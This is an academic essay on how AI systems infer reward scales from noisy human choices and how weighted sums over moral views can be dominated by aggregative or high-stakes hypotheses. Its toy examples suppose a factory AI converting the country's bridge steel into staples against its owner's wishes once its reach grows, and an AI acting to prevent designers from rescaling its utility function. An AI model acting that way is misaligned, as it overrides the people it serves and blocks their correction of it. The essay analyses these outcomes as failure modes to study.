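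The same is true when a person's reward is a weighted sum of several rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying all the weights and the person's "temperature" (the inverse of β) by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. It fixes the scale by making the weights add up to one. A person who chooses very decisively then counts as more consistent than others rather than as caring more.

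### One β for every hypothesis

Many researchers avoid the problem by leaving β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. One unit of reward is then the difference at which people pick the better of two options 73% of the time. If the AI uses the same β for every hypothesis, it has adopted a normalization rule.

In the factory example, suppose the owner repeatedly chooses between the same two batches of goods and picks the first 88% of the time. The first batch contains 10 more paperclips and 20 more staples than the second. If only paperclips matter, the 10 paperclips are worth 2 units, or 0.2 each, and if only staples matter, the 20 staples are worth 2 units, or 0.1 each. When the AI adds up its hypotheses, a paperclip under one therefore counts as much as two staples under the other. If the first batch had contained 40 more staples than the second and the owner had chosen the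 same way, a paperclip would have counted as much as four staples. The exchange rate depends on the contents of the batches, as it depended on the reference distribution in variance normalization, and those contents may be just as accidental.

A mistaken β does no harm to an agent with only one reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an AI with the wrong β learns the right reward function multiplied by a positive number, so it still ranks all policies correctly. This remains true even if the size of the error depends on what the person's reward function is. (Some training programs, including GRPO, remove the multiplier anyway when they divide by the spread of the rewards.)

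An error in β distorts a weighted sum when it varies with the reward function. The owner might be careful about paperclips but careless about staples, so that β would be 1 if paperclips were what mattered and 0.1 if staples were. A staple would then be worth 1 unit under the staple hypothesis, but an AI that assumes a β of 1 throughout would value it at 0.1, giving staples a tenth of the weight they should have.

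If the AI is also uncertain about β, the two-envelopes problem returns. Suppose it has 99% credence that β is 1 and 1% that it is 0.001. A reward gap that produces an 88% preference is 2 units in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The average is about 22, of which 20 comes from the improbable case. If the AI instead measures gaps by how noticeable they are, the gap is 2 in both cases, so the average is also 2. The data fit both calculations equally well.

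### Why mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

If β is known, however, noisy choices determine the scale. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an AI can work out the exact reward for everything that can happen in the environment if it has unlimited data on how a noisily rational person compares every possible stretch of behavior. If the person compares only complete histories from the starting point, the data still determine the scale, but not exactly how the reward is spread over time.

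A robot would learn less from a person who never made mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices don't determine the scale of the person's rewards, even when the options are gambles.

As Skalse and colleagues stress, their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people picked the worse option 12% of the time whatever was at stake, we could not infer the size of the gap from an 88% preference. Less extreme changes to the noise also matter. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rival model in which the noise is normally distributed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that people get wrong only once in a million times is about seven times as large as one they get wrong 12% of the time. Under the rival model, it is only four times as large. It is hard to tell from everyday choices which model is right, and the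 two differ most on the largest gaps.

Even an AI that assumes the right form of noise has to estimate β, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this with simulated people in small grid worlds and then with human volunteers. An AI that assumed too high a β often learned the wrong reward, while one that assumed too low a β lost much less. This is because an AI that assumes a high β treats slips as strong evidence about the reward. If the true gap is 2 and the true β is 1, the person picks the worse option 12% of the time. An AI that assumes a β of 5 expects this only once in 22,000 choices, so a single slip leads it to nearly rule out the correct reward function.

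Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when unsure how reliably a person chooses. This is good advice for an AI choosing among reward functions whose scales are already fixed. If the AI is also learning the scales, a low guess makes the rewards larger, as in the change from 2 units to 20. The increase cancels out if it affects every hypothesis equally, but a low guess for only one hypothesis gives that hypothesis extra weight.

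They also suggest estimating β in advance by giving people a practice task with a known reward function and measuring how often they make mistakes. In the simulations, four practice tasks with five pieces of feedback each were enough for a good estimate. That estimate depends on how noticeable one point of the practice reward is. To apply it to what the person wants, the AI has to assume that one unit of the unknown reward is equally noticeable, which was the assumption in question.

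### How one mistake limits the stakes

With a common β, mistakes also restrain hypotheses on which the stakes are enormous. Take a hypothesis on which A is better than B by *d*, and consider its *amplifications*, which rank everything as it does but make everything matter *k* times as much. If the person picks B, the probability of this mistake under an amplification is

1 / (1 + exp(β*kd*)), which is less than exp(−β*kd*)

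An amplification's influence on the AI's decisions is proportional to its credence times *k*. Its credence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the mistake. The table therefore shows how *k* times the probability of the mistake changes as *k* grows, for a small gap with β*d* equal to 0.01.

| *k* | Probability of the mistake | *k* times that probability |
|---|---|---|
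| 1 | 0.498 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | about 4 in 10⁴⁴ | about 4 in 10⁴⁰ |

The last column peaks at about 28, when *k* is about 128. The exponential falls faster than *k* grows, so no amplification has unlimited influence, however large the stakes it assigns to the choice. Mistakes over larger gaps set tighter limits. If the gap had been ten times as large, the peak would have been 2.8.

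Correct choices set no such limit, because the probability of a correct choice approaches 1 as *k* grows. A million-fold amplification of a hypothesis therefore fits a record without mistakes slightly better than the original does. Statisticians call this problem *separation*. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, study it in logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes using the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. When some combination of the predictors separates the two outcomes perfectly, no finite estimate fits best.

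A prior over *k* gives the AI a definite distribution, but the expected scale depends on how quickly the prior falls for large values. A common choice is the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls roughly as 1/*k*². Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under this prior, the average estimate of a predictor's effect is infinite or undefined whenever that predictor separates the outcomes by itself. Priors that fall faster, such as the normal distribution, avoid this problem.

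Their result applies to the amplifications. Suppose the prior density is 1/*k*² for every *k* above 1, and the AI sees one choice over a gap for which β*d* is 1. If the choice is correct, the expected value of *k* is about 15 when the AI ignores values above a million, 31 when it ignores values above a trillion, and infinite when it ignores none. If the choice is a mistake, the expected value is about 1.5 in all three cases, so a single error makes it finite even without a cutoff, which the prior alone does not.

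This protection has two weaknesses. First, it requires β to be the same for every amplification. If everything matters *k* times as much and the person is also *k* times less sensitive to value, every choice, including the mistaken ones, is exactly as probable as before. An AI that allows for such combinations can limit them only through its prior.

The other weakness is that people also make mistakes unrelated to value, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. Bajgar and colleagues mention models on which people choose perfectly apart from rare slips of this kind. Even if noisy rationality is right 99% of the time and the person answers at random in the remaining 1%, the probability of a mistake never falls below 0.5%. The last column of the table would then be at least 0.005*k*, which has no upper limit. A trillion-fold amplification would score 5 billion after one mistake.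 It would take six independent mistakes to bring its score below 1, and more for larger amplifications. The bound therefore depends on the noise model being correct about mistakes so improbable that nobody could ever check their frequency.

### Outcomes no one has chosen between

This restraint also does not limit the stakes a hypothesis assigns to outcomes that have never been among a person's options. Suppose that every batch the factory owner has considered contained at most 100 items. Under one hypothesis, each staple is worth 0.1 units. A second hypothesis assigns the same values to all these batches, but also assigns a trillion units to turning all the steel in the country into staples. Both give the same probability to everything the owner has done, so watching the owner cannot change their relative credence. If the AI's credence in the second hypothesis is one in a billion, that hypothesis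 still adds 1,000 units to the expected value of converting the steel, and it will probably determine what the AI does once that option is available.

Theoretical results on reward learning do not rule out such hypotheses. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that comparisons allow meaningful conclusions only about items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. Skalse and colleagues find that even unlimited data do not constrain the reward for events that cannot happen in the environment where the AI learned. They also prove that, if rewards can depend on where an action leads, several common kinds of data leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the AI's actions have different effects in a new environment. An upgrade to the factory could therefore make possible an outcome for which the AI has learned no reward.

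The AI could ask the owner about the steel. Under pure noisy rationality, one answer against converting it would practically eliminate the trillion-unit hypothesis. If the owner answers at random 1% of the time, the same answer reduces the hypothesis's credence relative to a rival by a factor of at most about 200. A version with the same prior probability and stakes 200 times as large would have as much influence after the answer as the first version had before it. Asking also helps only if someone thinks of the outcome in time.

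### People who differ in care and attention

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people, called annotators, who differ in how reliably they choose. Suppose one annotator picks A over B 88% of the time and another does so only 62% of the time. If both care equally about the difference between A and B, the first annotator's β is about four times the second's. If they are equally reliable, the second cares roughly a quarter as much about the difference. Their choices between A and B fit both explanations.

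Shejole and colleagues assume that annotators share a reward function and give each one a separate β. A perfect annotator has a β of 1, one who clicks at random has 0, and one who deliberately chooses the worse answer has −1. Because everyone is judging the same rewards, the data can show that one annotator is four times as reliable as another. The data cannot show the overall scale, since multiplying the rewards by any number and dividing every β by it leaves the choices equally probable. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by giving the rewards an average of zero and a root-mean-square size of 1, which is variance normalization over the items in the dataset. Their method works well even when many annotators click at random, but it cannot compare annotators who want different things.

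A related method predicts an annotator's reliability from background information such as age or education. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, find that the method can separate reliability from reward only if the researcher fixes part of the reliability formula in advance, because without that part the two enter the model only as a product.

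The difficulty grows if reliability varies from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, observes that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as small gaps in reward.

In Xing's main example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to notice. They pick B over C 88% of the time, because that difference is obvious. A majority is right about every pair, but the fitted reward puts B above A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to enough data ranks options by how often each wins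 on average, like the Borda rule in voting. When people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

More data would not correct the error. Xing proves that if attention can differ between comparisons, any reward function that ranks each pair as the majority does can explain the data. One could raise A's value from 2 to 2 million and assume that people are correspondingly less attentive to its advantages. If people may also have default tendencies, such as a liking for familiar formats, every reward function fits the data.

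Xing also measured how much reliability varies in practice, using 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the size of each difference was known, Xing could estimate β for each person, and the highest was six times the lowest. Response times added information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Recording response times could help developers distinguish a small gap from a large one that people cannot see. But judging angles is simpler than judging values, and response times still reflect how easily people notice a difference rather than how much it matters.

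### What a single fitted reward represents

When annotators want different things, fitting one reward function to all their choices combines their preferences in a way that nobody chose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user". This user's utilities usually aren't the average of everyone's.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two groups and two options. Seventy percent of people prefer a new option to the existing one by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the existing one by *M* units. With β at 1, the first group picks the new option 73% of the time, so that option wins at least 51% of all comparisons and the fitted reward favors it, however large *M* is. If *M* is 1,000, the new option is worse by about 299 units on average.

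More generally, they show that if the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average in which decisive people count for less. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. For a single comparison, the variance is 0.25 if the person is evenly split and about 0.01 if they pick the same option 99% of the time. Fitting one reward prevents a few people with enormous utilities from dictating the result, but it also gives less weight to people who really do have the most to lose.

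Aouad and colleagues propose a method that uses only which option most people prefer. They prove that it ranks options by their average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests with simulated users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It does not help with the two groups, whose utilities are far from symmetric, because a majority still picks the new option. The average also depends on a common unit of utility. The model assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so the method compares the strength of different people's preferences by how reliably they choose.

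Some of the loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues let each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, give everyone the same β, and compare the average utility a method achieves with the best possible average. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average when β is 5, or 20% when β is 10. The best possible guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because mild and strong preferences both start to produce nearly certain choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme case in which the comparisons look like complete indifference although one option has the highest average reward.

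An alternative is to learn several reward functions. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when annotators belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry reward has some error that no amount of data will remove. They fit one reward function for each hidden group and weight the groups according to the wording of the request. However, Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just choices between pairs.

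If a developer added the groups' rewards, the scale of those rewards would again depend on the assumption that every group has the same β. Shen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the groups' probabilities of choosing each answer. A group with a weight of 10% can then change the combined probability by at most 10 percentage points, whether it prefers an answer by 5 units or by 5 million.

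## Total and average views of population: how larger resources let one hypothesis decide

The trillion-unit hypothesis about steel had no effect on the factory AI until converting the country's steel became an option. That example was artificial, but some widely held moral views also gain influence as an agent's options grow. On an *aggregative hypothesis*, value is a sum over beings or goods, so an agent with more resources has more at stake in how it uses them. The clearest cases come from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes.

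### Three ways to value a population

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare several views about how good a population is. For *N* people whose average well-being is *w*, the main ones are:

- Total view: *N* · *w*
- Average view: *w*
- Critical-level view: *N* · (*w* − α)

On the critical-level view, an extra person improves the world only if that person's well-being is above α. The total view is the special case in which α is zero.

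Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average well-being of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so with equal credence in each, its expected value is higher by 87.5. As in the paperclip factory, rescaling one view can reverse the result. Greaves and Ord assume there is some fact about how the views compare, and argue that any fixed scale leads to the same choice once the population is large enough.

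Suppose *N* people have an average well-being of 10, and an agent can add one person at 1. On the total view, adding the person increases value by 1 whatever *N* is. On the average view, it reduces value by 9/(*N* + 1), which is 0.9 if there are nine people and about a billionth if there are ten billion. The agent should add the person if its credence in the total view is above 47% in the small world, or above about one in a billion in the large one. Multiplying the average view's values by a million only raises the population needed to produce the same result.

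They find the same pattern in two other choices: whether to benefit present people at some risk of human extinction, and whether present people should bear a burden so that humanity can settle other planets. In these choices the average view's stakes don't shrink, but they stay below some limit while the total view's stakes grow with the number of future people. The total view also prevails over *person-affecting* views, which count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever the agent does, and over *variable-value* views, on which extra lives add less and less value. Philosophers designed variable-value views to resemble the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones, but an agent divided between the total and average views tends to act more like the average view in small populations and the total view in large ones.

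Critical-level views are the exception, because their stakes grow as fast as the total view's. Greaves and Ord show that several such views together act like a single view whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. With 40% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10, the effective level is 2, so adding lives at welfare level 3 is an improvement. This assumes that both views use the same unit. If the critical-level view's unit counts for three times as much, the effective level rises to about 4.3, and adding the same lives makes things worse, however many are added.

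### Whether real populations are large enough

To test whether this matters in practice, Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a person-affecting view, assuming that both place the same value on benefiting someone who already exists. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. Suppose also that the present generation can reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. The expected gain is 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times as large as the loss on the person-affecting view, so the total view determines the choice even if credence in it is only about 1% of the credence in the person-affecting view. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million.

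These ratios depend on the shared unit. Greaves and Ord find that the total view can still prevail with a statistical normalization instead, but only under some versions and in more complicated circumstances.

Greaves and Ord also accept that someone might reject the weighted sum because of their results. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum will act on a version of this conclusion even if it has almost no credence in the total view. Greaves and Ord think this may justify changing the rule for extreme cases, but not for the extinction and settlement examples. They doubt that anyone could reasonably have less than about 1% credence in total and critical-level views, and they compare acting on a 1% chance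 to insuring a house. This is a good reply to the charge of fanaticism, but it doesn't justify the scale used to compare the views.

### A world of one person or of 10¹⁰⁰

The total and average views rank populations of the same size in the same way, so an agent could try to set the scale between them using a case where they agree. In a world of *n* people, giving one person an extra unit of well-being adds 1 to the total and 1/*n* to the average. To make this benefit count equally on both views, the agent has to multiply the average view's values by *n*, so the scaling factor depends on the population of the world it chooses.

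The table applies three choices of *n* to a decision between ten billion people with an average well-being of 10 and twenty billion with an average of 6.

| World in which the two views agree | Gain from the larger population on the total view | Loss on the average view | Credence in the total view needed to choose the larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 20 billion | 4 | About 1 in 5 billion |
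| 10 billion people | 20 billion | 40 billion | 67% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people | 20 billion | 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ | All but about 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

If the two views are scaled to agree in a world of one person, the total view almost always decides, whereas the average view does if they are scaled to agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Greaves and Ord's theorem still holds on the second scale, but the total view prevails only when the populations at stake approach 10¹⁰⁰. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ biological humans, or about 10³⁸ simulated lives per century. Even billions of years at that rate would produce far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

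The scale must also stay fixed as the population grows, as Greaves and Ord note. Suppose the agent instead rescales the views so that they always agree in its current world. In any large world, adding a person at 1 to a population with an average of 10 is then a loss of about 9 on the average view and a gain of 1 on the total view. The agent therefore needs about 90% credence in the total view to add the person, however much larger the population gets.

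### A threshold in resources

The same pattern can occur whenever one hypothesis has a limit that another lacks. Call a hypothesis *satiable* if resources can do only so much good under it, and let the most it can gain be 1. Under a rival aggregative hypothesis, each unit of resources adds *c*. An agent with *R* units has credence *p* in the aggregative hypothesis and 1 − *p* in the satiable one. If it must choose between fully achieving the satiable goal and spending everything on the aggregative one, it chooses the aggregative goal when

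*pcR* > 1 − *p*, or *R* > (1 − *p*) / (*pc*)

If *p* and *c* are both one in a thousand, the threshold is 999,000 units.

| Resources, *R* | Credence the aggregative hypothesis needs to decide | Its loudness if its credence is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% |

A smaller *c* delays the change but does not prevent it. If the agent's resources double every year, dividing *c* by a million delays it by only about 20 years.

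A satiable hypothesis does better if its goal needs few resources and the agent can divide what it has. Suppose the goal needs only *S* units, each of which contributes equally. As long as *S* is below the same threshold of 999,000, the agent will provide them and spend the rest on the aggregative goal. If the goal needs 10,000 units, for example, the agent will provide them even when it has a trillion. But this division cannot satisfy a hypothesis that implies most resources should be left alone, such as one on which wilderness is valuable.

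Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses people whose preferences have this shape. Someone's desire for personal comfort may level off while their desire to do good keeps growing in proportion to what they can spend. As they become richer, nearly all of each extra dollar goes to doing good, even if that desire was weak to begin with. Forethought warns that the desire that never levels off may not be for anything good. It could be a desire to build endless temples to a favored god or to collect galaxies as a hobby.

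Bostrom makes a similar point about a single moral theory with several parts. A theory might value both happy lives and diversity, which becomes harder to increase as the population grows. If at least one significant part is aggregative enough, the theory can still imply that losing cosmic resources would be enormously bad.

Hypotheses whose values grow faster with population can dominate aggregative ones in the same way. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* mentions "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average well-being by two to the power of the population. With 10,000 people, the multiplier is about 10³⁰¹⁰. Almost nobody believes this view, but it would easily outweigh the total view if its numbers were taken at face value.

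### An AI whose reach expands

Suppose the factory AI has 99.9% credence that its owner wants an order of paperclips filled and the steel in the country's bridges left in place. Achieving both has a value of 1, and failing at either has a value of 0. The AI has 0.1% credence in a hypothesis on which every ton of steel made into staples adds value. At first the AI can reach only 1,000 tons of steel, and its designers set *c* to 0.001 so that both functions have a range of 1.

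At this stage, leaving the bridges alone scores 0.999 and converting the steel scores 0.001, so the AI would reliably respect the owner's wishes in tests. Once it can reach more than 999,000 tons, converting the steel has the higher weighted sum, even though the AI's credences and utility functions have not changed.

The designers could instead rescale the staple function whenever the AI's reach grows, so that its range is always 1. The staple hypothesis would then never dominate the AI's decisions, but the AI would come to regret its earlier trades, as it did after the surprise upgrade to its staple line. With 1,000 tons in reach, it would accept an extra 0.05% risk of failing the owner in exchange for 600 tons of staples, since the weighted gain is 0.0006 and the weighted loss is 0.0005. After its reach grew to a million tons and the designers rescaled the function, those staples would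 be worth a thousandth as much, and the AI would give them all up to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. It would be left with no staples from the trade and an extra 0.04% risk of failing the owner, which is worse under one hypothesis and no better under the other. An AI that foresaw the rescaling would also have a reason to prevent it, because its later choices would be mistakes on its current scale.

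Fixing the scale once, for the largest reach the AI could ever have, avoids this inconsistency but requires a good guess about that reach. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that around the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who gave every view the same range between extinction and the best feasible future would then have had to cut the weight of a view that puts no upper limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in choices whose effects were already known. Forethought calls this absurd, since learning that more is possible shouldn't make such a view irrelevant.

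### Everything for one use

When every hypothesis is linear in resources, the weighted sum leaves no room for compromise. Suppose hypothesis *i* has credence *p*ᵢ, each unit of resources spent on its goal adds *c*ᵢ, and nothing else does. An agent that spends *x*ᵢ on each goal maximizes

Σ *p*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ, where the *x*ᵢ add up to *R*

By this measure, every unit, from the first to the last, does the most good where *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ is largest, so the agent puts all its resources into one goal. With equal scales and credences of 51% and 49%, they all go to the more probable hypothesis, but a 5% increase in the other hypothesis's scale would move them all to that one. A small error in the scale can therefore change what the agent does with all its resources, whereas diminishing returns would usually lead it to divide them.

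The linear hypotheses may be just as demanding. Forethought argues that if each region contributes separately to total value, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Most other arrangements are probably far less valuable on the same view. An agent that commits all its resources to the wrong hypothesis may therefore lose nearly all the value possible under the right one.

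### When many others exist anyway

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, challenge the contrast between the total and average views. They consider a large *background population*, people and animals whose lives the agent's choice does not affect. If the background contains *N* individuals with an average well-being of *z*, adding *m* individuals at *w* changes the overall average by

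*m*(*w* − *z*) / (*N* + *m*)

When *N* is much larger than *m*, this is almost exactly proportional to *m*(*w* − *z*). The average view then ranks options the same way as a critical-level view with α = *z*. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable-value views, and show that several egalitarian views also come to behave like sums over individuals.

The background population may well be large enough. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and cortical neuron count, with mice as the typical case, reduces their number to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population.

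They calculate how much ten billion present people should sacrifice, on the average view, to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume that future lives are twice as good as present ones, the background average is zero, and the risk is 50%. The last column converts their results to a risk reduction of one in a billion.

| Background population | Relative importance of the risk on the average view | Share of present well-being worth giving up |
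|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 4,001 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 20 million | 2% |

The total view, which is a critical-level view with α at zero, gives 20 million whatever the background population. With the largest background population, the average view therefore supports almost the same sacrifice as the total view.

This affects the threshold model because the average view is no longer satiable over the range of choices the agent faces. Its stakes now grow in proportion to resources, as the total view's do. Whether the two views agree then depends on the background population. If it is mostly small animals with short lives, *z* is probably close to zero or slightly negative, and both views favor adding happy people. If it is mostly flourishing alien civilizations, *z* could be high. If *z* is 10, for example, adding people with welfare 5 is a loss of 5 per person on the average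 view and a gain of 5 per person on the total view, provided a benefit to one person counts equally on both. The choice then depends on the agent's credences in the two views, regardless of how many people are at stake.

A large background population makes the average view behave like a critical-level view, but it also divides all of the average view's numbers by about *N*. If the agent had set the scale between the total and average views in a world of one person, the average view would have almost no influence in the larger world.

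Someone who finds it odd that ancient animals should affect present decisions could count only individuals in the agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who both follow this restricted average view can work against each other. The first chooses between creating a short life at welfare 0, which ends before the second person's decision, and a life at −1, which begins afterward. The second then chooses between three lives at 5 and one at 6. If the first creates the life at 0, the second will ignore it and choose the single life, for an average of 3 from the first person's position. So the first creates the life at −1, which leads the second to choose the three lives, and the average is 3.5. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three lives to this outcome, since it averages 3.75 from the first person's position and 5 from the second's.

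### Bounded and unbounded views

*No Easy Eutopia* considers a broader version of the same question, whether the value of the future has an upper limit. It uses the example of a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, confined to our solar system. On a bounded view, this future could achieve most of the value of the best possible one. On an unbounded view that is linear in resources, its value is negligible by comparison. Humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies, so even a perfect civilization that filled our galaxy would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

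A bounded view does not always behave like the satiable hypothesis in the model. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and there are many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, and Forethought concludes that the view ranks options much as an unbounded one would. The line may also be almost flat. If total value is 1 − e⁻ˣ and the background already puts *x* at 10, an extra unit of *x* adds less than a ten-thousandth of what it would add at zero. Such a view has little influence unless the agent rescales it.

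If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view can be satiable. Forethought objects that such views can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value.

To show how much the scale matters, Forethought divides credence equally among three views. In this version, the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on all three views.

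| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

A cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On the scale in the table, the cautious option scores 0.53 and the ambitious one scores −333.

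Forethought also compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the one bounded only above both treat suffering as having no limit, so they plausibly assign the same value to the worst future. The two bounded views plausibly assign the same value to the best future. Together, these assumptions multiply the unbounded view's numbers by 10,000. The cautious option then scores 167 and the ambitious one 1,667. Under variance normalization, the two options are about equally attractive, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

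Forethought finds two methods most plausible, variance and pairwise comparison. Under both, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. Forethought tentatively infers that unbounded views should have the most influence over choices among outcomes better than extinction. One possible reply is that views could trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones, which would leave unbounded views with very little influence in ours.

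Suppose the best use of resources might be 1,000, 100,000 or ten billion times as valuable as typical uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that if value rises by a larger factor than credence falls at each step, the most extreme hypothesis always contributes the most, and the expected value may be undefined.

### Aggregative views that oppose expansion

Some aggregative hypotheses give an agent reason not to use more resources. Suppose that settling a star system would produce 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. An agent has 80% credence that one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, and 20% credence that it cancels 10,000. If a unit of happiness has the same value under both hypotheses, settling is worth 999 under the first and −9,000 under the second, for a credence-weighted sum of −1,001. If a unit of suffering has the same value under both, settling is worth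 999 under the first and −0.9 under the second, for a sum of 799.

The number of star systems multiplies everything equally, so it doesn't change the sign. Tomasik's question about whether Jim's life was good overall had the same structure, but here the choice of unit determines whether the agent settles every star it can reach or none. The pairwise method would favor the shared unit of suffering, since Forethought considers it plausible that utilitarianism and a view that counts only suffering agree on how bad suffering is.

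The conflict is sharpest for views on which good has an upper limit and suffering doesn't. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If common-sense utopia is close to the limit, a future in which all of them are filled with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. On such a view, human survival is worse in expectation than extinction if the chance of such a future is above about one in 10²².

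Forethought takes this as a problem for bounded views, but an agent can find a view implausible and still have some credence in it. Suppose the agent's credence in this view is one in a million, it thinks the chance of the worst future is one in a billion, and all its remaining credence is in satiable views on which survival is worth at most 1. The expected loss from survival is then about ten million times the largest possible gain, so the satiable views cannot outweigh it even though the agent has almost all its credence in them. A view on which good is also unlimited could outweigh the loss if the agent had enough credence in that view and thought a very good future likely enough.

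## A near-absolute ban on lying: moral theories that claim enormous stakes

Aggregative views gain influence as an agent's resources grow. Other moral theories can dominate an agent's decisions without that growth because they claim enormous stakes. For example, an agent might have 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a near-absolute ban on lying, which permits a lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The ban's weight here comes from the stakes it claims, whereas range normalization gave the ban its weight when Sophie had to tell the truth to the murderer at her door.

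Suppose that saving a life has a value of 1 on both views. Lying to save *N* people is then worth *N* under utilitarianism and *N* − 10¹⁰⁰ under the ban, so the credence-weighted sum is

*N* − 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = *N* − 10⁹⁴

The agent may lie only if lying would save more than 10⁹⁴ people. Just over eight billion people are alive, so the agent must tell the truth even if they all die as a result. Becoming more confident in utilitarianism would hardly help, because the agent could lie to save everyone alive only if its credence in the ban were below about one in 10⁹⁰.

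### What makes a rule fanatical

A rule is fanatical if it lets a theory this improbable determine the choice because of its stakes. But an improbable theory can also determine the choice harmlessly. In an example from Szabo and colleagues, two theories with equal credence disagree about two options by equal and opposite amounts, and a third theory with 1% credence breaks the tie.

Their formal definition therefore counts a rule as fanatical only if the weakness is systematic. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, one could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that would alone determine the ranking. They prove that the credence-weighted sum is *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero. The proof gives the added theory gaps between options so large that they outweigh all the others, even after multiplication by a tiny credence. With one-in-a-million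 credence in the ban, an exchange rate of 10¹⁶ lives per lie would be enough to stop the agent from lying to save everyone alive.

### Amplifications

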